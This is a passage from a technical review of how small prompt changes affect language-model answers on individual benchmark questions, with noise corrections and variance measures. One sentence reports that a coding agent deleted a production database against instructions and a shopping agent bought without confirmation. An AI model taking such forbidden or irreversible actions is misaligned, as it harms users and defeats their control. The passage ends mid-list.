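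More flexible scoring has not always removed the swings in accuracy. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues collected 250 million outputs from open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and matched each output to the option closest in meaning. Accuracy could still vary by more than 10 points. OLMo's accuracy ranged from 1 to 99 percent on a test of everyday reasoning, though part of that range may come from the order of the options. Some prompts always put the correct option first, which would raise the score of a model that tends to choose the first option.

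Newer work gives some support to the view that averages are the right summary. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines how often models choose to attend to a living being before an object. A language model rewrote the 285 test prompts, and two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the task. On the 262 remaining rewrites, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in its average behaviour. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable under changes of style. A developer who picks a prompt for its average performance may therefore get some stability as well.

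### The same answers, question by question

Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers, which gives evidence about single cases. For each benchmark they drew 50 questions and collected one model's answers under all 12 templates. Three students marked each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the result was the same under every template.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
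|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence of robustness. But by the same figures, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27 percent of the questions (80 of 300), and on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions.

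On ARC-Challenge, 14 percent of Gemma-2's results depended on the template, but its accuracy barely changed. If 140 results on a 1,000-question benchmark were right or wrong at random under each template and the rest never changed, accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.006. This is close to the 0.005 that Hua and colleagues measured for this model with the judge.

Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict standard, though. If a model has an independent 98 percent chance of answering a question correctly under each template, it will get all 12 right only 78 percent of the time. A question with a single odd result falls into the same category as one with an even split.

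Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement between templates with the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 over all six benchmarks. When answers are scored right or wrong, this means two randomly chosen templates can disagree on at most (1 − 0.81)/2 of the questions, or about 9 percent. On GPQA Diamond, where kappa was 0.67, the limit is about 16 percent. A user who switches from one reasonable template to another should therefore expect far fewer changed results than the 27 percent figure suggests.

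The samples are also small. With 50 questions, the 52 percent for GPQA Diamond has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 38 to 65 percent. Some of the apparent changes may come from the marking, especially on NarrativeQA, where the students agreed with one another least. On MATH, the templates used different worked examples, so wording alone may not explain the changes. For GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted model, some changes may be ordinary differences between runs.

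### Brittlebench and the worst perturbation in each group

The templates in this study changed only the text around the question, whereas typos can alter the question itself. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, solved 90 percent of 100 grade-school maths problems, but only 70 percent after the researchers added typos. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still calls prompt sensitivity "a well-documented phenomenon".

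Brittlebench covers a wider range of perturbations and gives the broadest evidence against the claim that models are mostly robust. Romanou and colleagues tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, along with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Newer versions have since superseded both commercial models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the eight models lost across six multiple-choice benchmarks.

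| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For paraphrases, the results are close to those of Hua and colleagues. No model except GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o's paraphrases may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Word-level changes lowered every model's score by at least 6 points, so even the average shows a problem.

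Each figure in the table is the loss under the most harmful perturbation in its group. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 6.5-point loss comes from inserting runs of extra spaces, while the average loss over all six word-level changes is 3.2 points. Padding with quotation marks lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, but padding with spaces or blank lines raised it, and the three types of padding raised it by 0.2 points on average. A company that expects a mixture of such changes would see results closer to the averages. The default typo setting is also severe, since each word has a 50 percent chance of a typo.

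Llama-3.1-8B had the largest loss, which the abstract gives as about 21 percent. Its accuracy fell from 43.5 to 21.9 percent when the researchers padded the prompts with quotation marks. Scoring may explain part of this, because the software looked for the chosen letter inside a special answer tag and did not use a judge to interpret replies without one. When the prompts also contained worked examples, the same padding reduced accuracy from 33.1 to 10.7 percent. Guessing among four or five options would give 20 to 25 percent, so the model probably often failed to produce the tag rather than just choosing wrong answers.

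Strict scoring is easier to defend for code. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6 to 1.8 percent, because models copied the broken spacing into their code and wrote lines such as "return numbe r". The program would not run, even though a lenient judge might recognise the intended logic.

A single perturbation also changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. This measure is sensitive because one swap between neighbours counts as a change, and some models scored close together on the original questions. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, were only 1.7 points apart. Without worked examples, the rank correlation between original and perturbed prompts was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 for padding with blank lines. A ranking from a single format is therefore a reasonable guide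 to which models are far apart, but it does not reliably order near equals. Because each test was run only once, it is also unclear how often repeating the original test would have reordered the models.

### How much of the variation lies within questions

Brittlebench also has a measure that doesn't depend on whether average accuracy changes. Write Y for the result on one question under one perturbation, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Romanou and colleagues split its variance into two parts:

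Var(Y) = variance of the questions' average results + average variance within a question

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second part is large when the model answers the same question correctly under some perturbations and incorrectly under others. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. An invented example with four questions shows how the score works.

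| Question | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Accuracy is 50 percent in every column, but half of the variation lies within questions. The total variance is 0.25. The variance of the four question averages is 0.125, and the average variance within a question is also 0.125, so the brittleness score is 0.5.

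In Brittlebench, the brittleness score was about one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The score is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between versions of the same question, not the share of answers that changed. Doubling this within-question variance gives the probability that two randomly drawn versions of a question lead to different results. That probability is about 23 percent for a model with 65 percent accuracy and a score of 0.5, and about 9 percent for one with 75 percent accuracy and a score of 0.25.

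With one run per prompt, these scores are upper limits, since they also include ordinary variation between runs. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would have a brittleness score near 1, even though the prompts had no effect on it. The score also depends on which perturbations the researchers include, and harsher ones raise it.

More than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA was within questions, while on ARC and three other benchmarks most of it was between questions. Using human marking, Hua and colleagues similarly found far more changed results on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-Challenge. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have reached similar levels of competence on MMLU and GPQA, so robustness becomes the main difference between them. Guessing could also produce this pattern on GPQA, because a guessed answer can easily change when the prompt does.

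## The view that reliability has to be judged case by case

In an average score, newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. People who want reliability judged case by case object that if a model's answer about one patient's drug dose goes from right to wrong, a corrected answer about someone else doesn't help that patient.

Small input changes can do more harm in AI agents, because some of an agent's steps are irreversible. Zhang and colleagues argue that a changed answer at a single step can trigger such an action or affect a series of later decisions. Rabanser and colleagues describe two harmful actions by agents. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that can shop online, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They don't link either incident to a small input change, so the examples show how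 harmful a single failure can be, not how often perturbations cause one.

Most failures do much less harm than that. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says that agents typically have many benign failures and a few catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent could otherwise still get a good average. They follow industries such as aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

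Even so, their score for robustness to rewording is average accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by average accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. In the earlier typo example, where the model lost 60 right answers and gained 55, the same formula would give 0.695 / 0.70 = 0.993, close to a perfect score, although 115 answers flipped.

### When a gain does not make up for a loss

A defender of averages can reply that weighting errors by harm accounts for severity. If a wrong dose does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong opening time, it can count a thousand times as much. This works for severity, but a weighted average still assumes that a gain and a loss of equal weight cancel, and in some common situations they don't.

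Suppose a company tests a model on 1,000 recurring questions, lets it handle the 700 it got right and gives the other 300 to staff. If typos then cause 60 losses and 55 gains, the company has errors on 8.6 percent of the work it had entrusted to the model. The gains are worthless to it, because they fall on questions that staff already handle. (Some of the 60 might have gone wrong on a second run without typos.)

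Tasks with many steps are another such situation. An agent that must get ten independent steps right, with a 0.95 chance on each, completes the task 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of the time. If some irrelevant text raises nine of the chances to 1 and lowers the tenth to 0.5, the average chance per step is still 0.95, but the agent completes the task only 50 percent of the time. When every step has to succeed, the chances multiply, and for a given average their product is highest when they are all equal. The success rate would fall less for an agent that can notice and correct a bad step.

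Sensitivity to wording also raises a question of fairness. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, point out that people phrase the same request differently depending on their language skills, cultural background and dialect. If getting a right answer depends on wording, some groups could consistently get worse answers while the average score stays the same.

These arguments matter to people who rely on the same cases repeatedly, chain many steps together, or are responsible for how errors affect different users. They don't help a user who has one new question and doesn't know how its wording will affect the answer. For that user, the average is still the best estimate of reliability.

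### Ten gibberish texts, eight models and four benchmarks

How large the offsetting changes are is an empirical matter, and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the broadest attempt to measure them. They made up a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings, each three to eight letters long, and removed any that resembled common English words. From it they built ten texts of 10,000 tokens each and put them in front of questions from four benchmarks:

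- MMLU-Pro, with 500 questions
- GPQA Diamond, with 190 questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 500 very hard questions
- SimpleQA Verified, with 500 short factual questions

Eight models answered every question 20 times without gibberish and 20 times with it, using each gibberish text twice. The researchers turned reasoning off or, where that was impossible, set it to the lowest level. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, graded the replies. Developers have since released stronger models than the eight tested.

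The researchers report two measures besides the mean effect. Instability (INS) is the mean absolute change, and worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the average loss among the worst-affected 10 percent of questions:

INS = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

WTD = −(average of the lowest 10 percent of the Δᵢ)

Suppose the gibberish is tested on 20 questions. It lowers the chance of a correct answer by 0.8 on one question and 0.4 on another, raises it by 0.7 and 0.5 on two more, and does not change it on the other 16. The mean effect is zero. The mean absolute change is 2.4/20, or 0.12, and the worst-tail degradation is the average of the two losses, 0.6. If the gibberish had caused only the two gains, the mean absolute change would be 0.06 and the worst-tail degradation would be zero.

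The table shows the results for MMLU-Pro. For both measures, the researchers subtracted an estimate of what sampling noise alone would produce.

| Model | Accuracy without gibberish (%) | Mean effect (points) | Mean absolute change (points) | Worst-tail degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
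| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The clearest example is gpt-4.1. Its overall accuracy was the same with and without gibberish, to within a tenth of a point, but its chance of answering correctly changed by 4.3 points on the average question and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

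### How much of the change cancels

A large mean absolute change does not have to come from gains and losses that cancel. Gains and losses, each averaged over all questions, add up to the mean absolute change, and the difference between them is the mean effect. Therefore

average loss = (mean absolute change − mean effect) / 2

For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, losses and gains both come to about 2.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA Diamond had the largest mean absolute change in the study, 13.6 points, with a mean effect of +8.5. By this formula, its gains averaged about 11 points and its losses about 2.6, so roughly four-fifths of the change was improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SimpleQA had a mean absolute change of 6.9 points and a mean effect of −5.9, so almost all of the change was loss. The Gemini and DeepSeek shifts would both have been visible from accuracy alone.

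The mean effect was within one point of zero in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so accuracy gives little or no sign of a problem in those cases. Worst-tail degradation was highest for Mistral Large 3 on GPQA Diamond, where the model's chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 53.2 points on the 19 worst-affected questions. Across the whole benchmark, the mean absolute change was 11.3 points but the mean effect was −3.0, so comparing the two accuracies would show only a modest decline.

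Low values also need careful interpretation. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had a mean effect of −0.2, a mean absolute change of 1.0 and a worst-tail degradation of 5.4, but it answered only 3.8 percent of the questions correctly, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The result for gpt-5.5 on SimpleQA is better evidence of stability, because it answered 50.0 percent correctly and had a mean effect of −0.9, a mean absolute change of 2.4 and a worst-tail degradation of 11.0. Grok 4.20 answered only 19.5 percent correctly and had a mean effect of −0.4, but its values on the other two measures (4.7 and 20.7) were about twice those of gpt-5.5.

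Zhang and colleagues also find that the change is concentrated in a few questions. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together account for 88.3 percent of all the absolute change. This is consistent with a small number of fragile cases, but it doesn't prove that the gibberish affected those cases in particular, because sampling noise is concentrated too. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, shows no noise. In their simulations of noise for gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the mean absolute change is 2.2 and the worst-tail degradation is 11.0, so practically all the spurious losses fall in the worst tenth. The observed values, 6.5 and 30.7 before the correction, are almost three times as large, which is the evidence for a real effect.

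### The mistakes that appear and disappear

To see how the answers differed, Zhang and colleagues took the questions on which gpt-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. For each question, they drew five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, one from each condition, and had gpt-5.5 classify the mistake. The table shows the percentage of mistakes in each category for three of the benchmarks. "Corrected" mistakes come from questions where accuracy rose with gibberish, and "introduced" mistakes from questions where it fell.

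| Type of mistake | MMLU-Pro, corrected | MMLU-Pro, introduced | GPQA Diamond, corrected | GPQA Diamond, introduced | Humanity's Last Exam, corrected | Humanity's Last Exam, introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved a different problem | 21.1 | 6.3 | 18.9 | 4.8 | 31.4 | 19.4 |
| Wrong fact | 21.1 | 7.4 | 24.4 | 26.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 |
| Wrong rule or method | 21.1 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 25.7 | 42.9 | 38.8 |
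| Wrong calculation | 36.8 | 61.6 | 23.3 | 42.9 | 12.9 | 6.2 |

On SimpleQA, wrong facts accounted for at least 96 percent of the mistakes made only with gibberish and of those made only without it. For example, when asked which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, gpt-5.4 correctly named Liverpool without gibberish but named Napoli with it. On one MMLU-Pro question, the model gave the expected answer only with gibberish. The question asked for the lowest price that avoids a short-term loss on a saw with $13 in direct costs and $10 in overheads. Without gibberish, the model added the two and answered $23. With gibberish, it reasoned that overheads don't change in the short run and answered $13, as expected.

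On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the gibberish introduced calculation errors more than any other kind, while misread problems made up a larger share of the errors in questions that improved. The gibberish apparently does not correct the same mix of errors that it introduces. A single model assigned the error labels, which describe what was wrong with an answer but not how a string of random letters affected it.

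### Other kinds of context and other lengths

Because few users will paste 10,000 tokens of random letters into a prompt, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-5.4 with random tokens from a model's vocabulary, with random web pages, and with a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three changed the answers to individual questions, and the earlier questions and answers produced the largest mean absolute change, which suggests that the effect is not limited to gibberish. The researchers think this context disturbs the model most because its format is closest to the task. Of the four contexts, gibberish gave the highest worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro and the lowest on SimpleQA, so the most harmful context on one benchmark may not be the most harmful on another.

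Different contexts tended to affect the same questions, but the correlation between their per-case effects was weak, averaging 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Noise in the estimates lowers these figures. The average correlation was 0.70 with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model for which the researchers could read the probability of the right option directly, without repeated runs. The model itself or the shorter, 1,000-token contexts in that test could also explain part of the difference.

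The length of the added text matters more for which questions it affects than for whether it has an effect. Ten tokens of gibberish, a handful of made-up words, were enough to cause measurable changes on MMLU-Pro. Worst-tail degradation kept rising up to 10,000 tokens for gpt-5.4 but levelled off after 100 for gpt-5.5. The per-case effects at 10 and 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 for gpt-5.4 and 0.54 for gpt-5.5, but between 10 and 10,000 tokens the correlation was only 0.08 and 0.24. A developer who finds the fragile questions with a short context therefore can't assume that the same ones will be fragile with a long one.

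### Opposite effects within one case

Zhang and colleagues average over the ten gibberish texts before they take the absolute value, so opposite effects of different texts on the same question cancel. The absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values:

|(1/M) Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀)| ≤ (1/M) Σⱼ |sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀|

The left side is the size of the per-case effect as the researchers define it. The right side is the average change a user would see with one of the texts, since a real prompt contains one context rather than a mixture of ten. The published figures are therefore a lower limit on that change, apart from errors in the estimates.

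Two runs per text are too few to estimate each sᵢⱼ, but they could show how much the texts differ overall. In the earlier example, the model gets a question right 90 percent of the time with five of the texts and 10 percent of the time with the other five. Two runs with the same text would both be right or both be wrong 82 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for two runs with different texts. If the choice of text didn't affect the results, the two figures would be equal. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison, although their design allows it.

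### "Please" and "I order you"

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) avoided this kind of averaging by comparing single prompts and running each one many times. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question". Each model answered every question 100 times with each prompt, at temperature zero.

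The overall difference between the two prompts was small for GPT-4o. The researchers counted how many questions it got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. These counts differed between the prompts by 0, 3.5 and 4 percent of the questions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the three differences was significant, at 6.6 percent.

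The differences were far larger on single questions. GPT-4o's share of correct answers differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. The report lists the ten largest differences in each direction, and all 20 are at least 22 points. If no other question changed, the mean absolute change over the whole benchmark would be 3.6 points, but the mean effect would be only 0.4 points because differences in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

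Among 198 comparisons, some will show large differences by chance, and the published p-values don't correct for that. With a strict correction (dividing the 5 percent threshold by 198), 17 of the 20 differences would still be significant. This assumes the 100 runs were independent. At temperature zero, the variation probably came from how the company's servers batch requests, so runs made close together may resemble one another. A change in traffic between the two sets of runs could then look like an effect of politeness. Running one of the prompts another 100 times would have tested this.

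Meincke and colleagues find it hard to know in advance whether a prompting technique will help on a given question. However, they consider differences between prompts secondary when measuring a model over a whole dataset.

### One question in many wordings

Faghih and colleagues studied paraphrases of the question itself and treated each wording separately. They tested 13 models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500. The models included GPT-4o, six sizes of Qwen 3, and GPT-4.1, which was also in the gibberish experiment. Stronger models are now available.

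GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following instructions to, for example, reorder the clauses or adopt a formal tone. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase meant the same as the original question, and a second, smaller model checked that each implied the other. Five people examined about 1,250 pairs, and their judgements matched the automatic ones in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

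Each model answered with deterministic decoding, so in principle it gives one fixed answer per wording. For the factual benchmarks, a panel of four models labelled each reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Faghih and colleagues then calculated several figures for each model:

- The majority-vote accuracy is the share of questions for which "correct" is the most frequent label across the wordings.
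- The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose label under the original wording differs from the most frequent label.
- Best-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in at least one wording.
- All-paraphrases accuracy is the share that it gets right in every wording.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording (%) | Majority vote (%) | Mismatch rate (%) | Best case (%) | All paraphrases (%) |
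|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 56.3 | 16.4 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2 | 62.4 | 13.7 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 37.4 | 7.0 |

In the last row, Qwen 3 1.7B had the same accuracy by majority vote as with the original wording, yet the label changed on 23.12 percent of the questions (89 of 385). Only about half of these changes affected correctness, with about 22 right answers lost and 22 gained. The rest were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which may also matter to a user, since a false answer can do harm that an admission of ignorance does not. The lost answers made up about a third of the 65 that this small model originally got right.

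For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the gap between best-case and all-paraphrases accuracy is 27.2 points, so on more than a quarter of the questions the model was right on some wordings and wrong on others. Adding paraphrases can widen the gap, because each one gives the model another chance to succeed or fail. Paraphrases that change a question's meaning can also affect it. People and the automatic checks agreed on 98 percent of the TruthfulQA pairs. If the other 2 percent did change the meaning, about 15 percent of eight-paraphrase sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase. All-paraphrases accuracy is therefore probably too low.

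On GSM8K, the researchers tested a stricter filter that also required GPT-5 to accept each paraphrase. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed near 13 percent for GPT-3.5. Imperfect paraphrases may explain up to half of the mismatches on this benchmark for the strongest models and hardly any for the weakest.

Because each wording gets only one answer, the mismatch rate counts a switch between two nearly tied answers as a full mismatch, even though s under ordinary sampling may have barely changed. For the hosted GPT models, rounding differences on the servers may also have caused some changes unrelated to the wording.

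Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as a sign of knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve, since a model is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly. They tried to draw on this knowledge by asking models to paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, by 2.4 points for GPT-4.1. But the method had a serious drawback for some models. GPT-3.5 gained 3.1 points in correct answers, but its incorrect answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent because it declined to answer far less often.

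### Earlier measures for single cases

Researchers had proposed case-level measures before 2026. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected that comparing prompt templates by their average scores misses cases that are right under one template and wrong under another. Their PromptSensiScore is the absolute difference between the results of two prompts for the same case, averaged over all pairs of prompts and then over all cases. If a model gets a question right with 6 of 12 prompts, 36 of the 66 pairs give different results and the question scores 0.55. With 11 of 12 right, it scores 0.17. When each result is either right or wrong, the overall score is the probability that two different prompts, chosen at random for a random case, give different results. Zhuo and colleagues take a score below 0.1 to indicate robustness.

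The score also works for open-ended replies if a judge grades them from 0 to 1. In these tests, the models were steadier on requests that draw on established knowledge, such as fixing computer problems, than on coding or creative work.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, ignore the right answer altogether. They object that accuracy treats a model that repeats one wrong answer the same as a model that gives a new wrong answer each time. For N wordings x₁ to x_N of one request and the model's replies y₁ to y_N, they calculate

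ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |log P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

Here P(yⱼ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives reply yⱼ to wording xᵢ, and Lⱼ is the number of tokens in the reply. The index is the average of ψ over all requests. If a model replies "B" to both wordings of a request, with a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other, ψ is log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, even though the visible answer is the same.

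This makes the index useful for finding sensitivity that has not yet changed an answer. With the chat version of Llama-3-8B, template changes gave an index of 1.05 on MMLU questions, while paraphrases gave only 0.13. On open-ended requests, template changes gave 0.15 and paraphrases 0.41. However, calculating the index requires the model's token probabilities. The index also doesn't measure whether a change of wording made an answer better or worse, so Chatterjee and colleagues present it as an addition to accuracy.

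### Results with an unchanged rerun

Some newer work compares changes in individual cases with the changes that occur when the same prompt is run again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a language model that judges which of two replies is better, under default instructions and seven variants. Total scores could stay close while verdicts on individual prompts differed. In the October runs, most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and the judge reversed its choice of winner on only 2.9 to 5.1 percent of the prompts, depending on the variant. All seven variants matched the default verdict on 162 prompts, and all seven differed from it on 30. Those 30 are not necessarily the most fragile cases, because a single unusual verdict in the default run would also make every variant differ from it.

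*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) covers 19 models that accept images. Each model judged the portraits six times, with different labelled examples in the prompt. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable, yet it changed its answer at least once on 11.4 percent of the portraits. The average over all models was 25.7 percent. These figures include ordinary variation between runs, and six attempts give an answer several chances to change, so comparing just two attempts is more informative. Between two attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 6.8 percent of its answers when the examples changed and 1.5 percent when they stayed the same.

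## The view that much case-level change is sampling noise

If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its answer will flip between correct and incorrect in half of all pairs of runs, even when the prompt is identical. A typo added before the second run may therefore have no more effect than rerunning the same prompt, in which case examples of flipped answers are not evidence that the model is sensitive to typos.

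Several researchers make parts of this argument, though none claims that perturbations have no effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that randomness alone could explain a difference between a single output before an edit and a single output after it. Romanou and colleagues call their estimate of prompt sensitivity an upper bound for this reason. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that single-sample tests risk confusing sampling noise with the effects of prompts, and its results show that the size of this risk depends on what is measured. Prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas, and sampling noise explained 11 percent. For fluency, meaning the number of ideas, prompts explained 4 percent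 and sampling noise 34 percent.

### Wang's two kinds of variance

The variance of a model's results on a benchmark has two parts, which Wang calls data variance and prediction variance:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance arises because some questions are harder than others, and prediction variance arises because the model gives different answers to the same question. When answers are scored as right or wrong, and s is the probability that the model answers a question correctly, the data variance is the variance of s across questions and the prediction variance is the average of s(1−s). A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong has a data variance of 0.25 and a prediction variance of zero. If s is 0.5 on every question, the data variance is zero and the prediction variance is 0.25. Both models score about 50 percent,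 and a single run per question can't distinguish them.

Wang applies the same split to the difference between two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability, so much of the data noise cancels, while the random variation in each model's answers (the prediction noise) remains. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, paired prediction noise usually exceeded paired data noise. On the MATH500 benchmark, the standard error due to the data was typically less than half the standard error due to prediction. For two coding models trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth as large.

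Wang also finds that a simple formula fits many benchmarks. If similar models have an accuracy of p, two independent runs will disagree on about p(1−p) of the questions, or 21 percent when accuracy is 70 percent. In the earlier typo example, accuracy was also about 70 percent and the flip rate was 11.5 percent. By this formula, rerunning the original questions could easily have produced that many flips.

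These results concern pairs of models, and Wang did not measure how perturbations affect one model. The same method would work for that, with the original prompts replacing one model and the perturbed prompts replacing the other. The paired data variance would then be the variance of the real per-case effects, and the paired prediction variance would be sampling noise. If the objection is right, the variance of the real effects should be close to zero. Wang counts prompt formatting among the possible sources of prediction noise. That makes sense when comparing models, but a user who sends one prompt in one format gets the effect of that format, not an average over formats.

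### What chance alone produces

Repeated runs reduce sampling noise but don't eliminate it. Suppose a model's probability of answering a question correctly, s, is 0.5 both with and without a perturbation, and each condition is run 20 times. Each measured share of correct answers has a variance of 0.25/20 = 0.0125, so the difference between them has a variance of 0.025. The estimated per-case effect therefore has a standard deviation of 0.158 and an average size, ignoring sign, of about 0.126, although the real effect is zero.

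On a benchmark made up of such questions, sampling noise alone would produce a measured mean absolute change of about 12.6 points. The only way to lower this noise floor is to run each question more times. Adding questions doesn't lower it, because absolute values can't cancel out. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the floor.

One way to remove the noise is to work with variances, which add when errors are independent:

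variance of measured effects = variance of real effects + average of [s₀(1−s₀)/n₀ + s₁(1−s₁)/n₁]

Here s₀ and s₁ are a case's chances of a correct answer without and with the perturbation, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of runs. Subtracting the last term from the measured variance leaves the variance of the real effects. If s₀ and s₁ are estimated from the same runs, s(1−s) is slightly too small on average, and dividing by n₀−1 and n₁−1 instead corrects for this. Wang uses an equivalent correction for pairs of models. In a test on MATH500 with five runs per question, the uncorrected estimate of the paired data variance had an error of about 70 percent, even with 2,000 questions.

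Suppose a perturbation leaves s at 0.9 on 900 of 1,000 questions, lowers it from 0.9 to 0.4 on 50, and raises it from 0.4 to 0.9 on the other 50. With 20 runs per condition, the measured effects would have a variance of about 0.035. Subtracting the noise term of about 0.010 leaves 0.025, the true variance of the effects.

Subtracting a noise floor from the mean absolute change is less exact. In this example, the measured value would be about 0.116 and the floor about 0.076, which leaves 0.040 instead of the real value of 0.05. Noise adds most to the absolute value when the real effect is zero. When the real effect is a drop of 0.5, errors in the two directions mostly cancel, so subtracting the whole floor tends to remove too much.

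Picking out the questions with the largest measured losses also exaggerates the average loss, because it selects questions with unlucky runs. Among 1,000 questions with s = 0.5 and no real effect, the 100 with the largest measured losses would show an average loss of about 28 points. If the researcher ran those 100 questions again in both conditions, the average loss would be close to zero. Researchers can avoid this error by using one set of runs to choose the questions and a separate set to measure the loss.

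### Noise in the gibberish experiment

Zhang and colleagues estimate their noise floor with a bootstrap, which creates artificial experiments by drawing again from the real data:

1. Take a question's 20 runs without gibberish, for example 14 right and 6 wrong.
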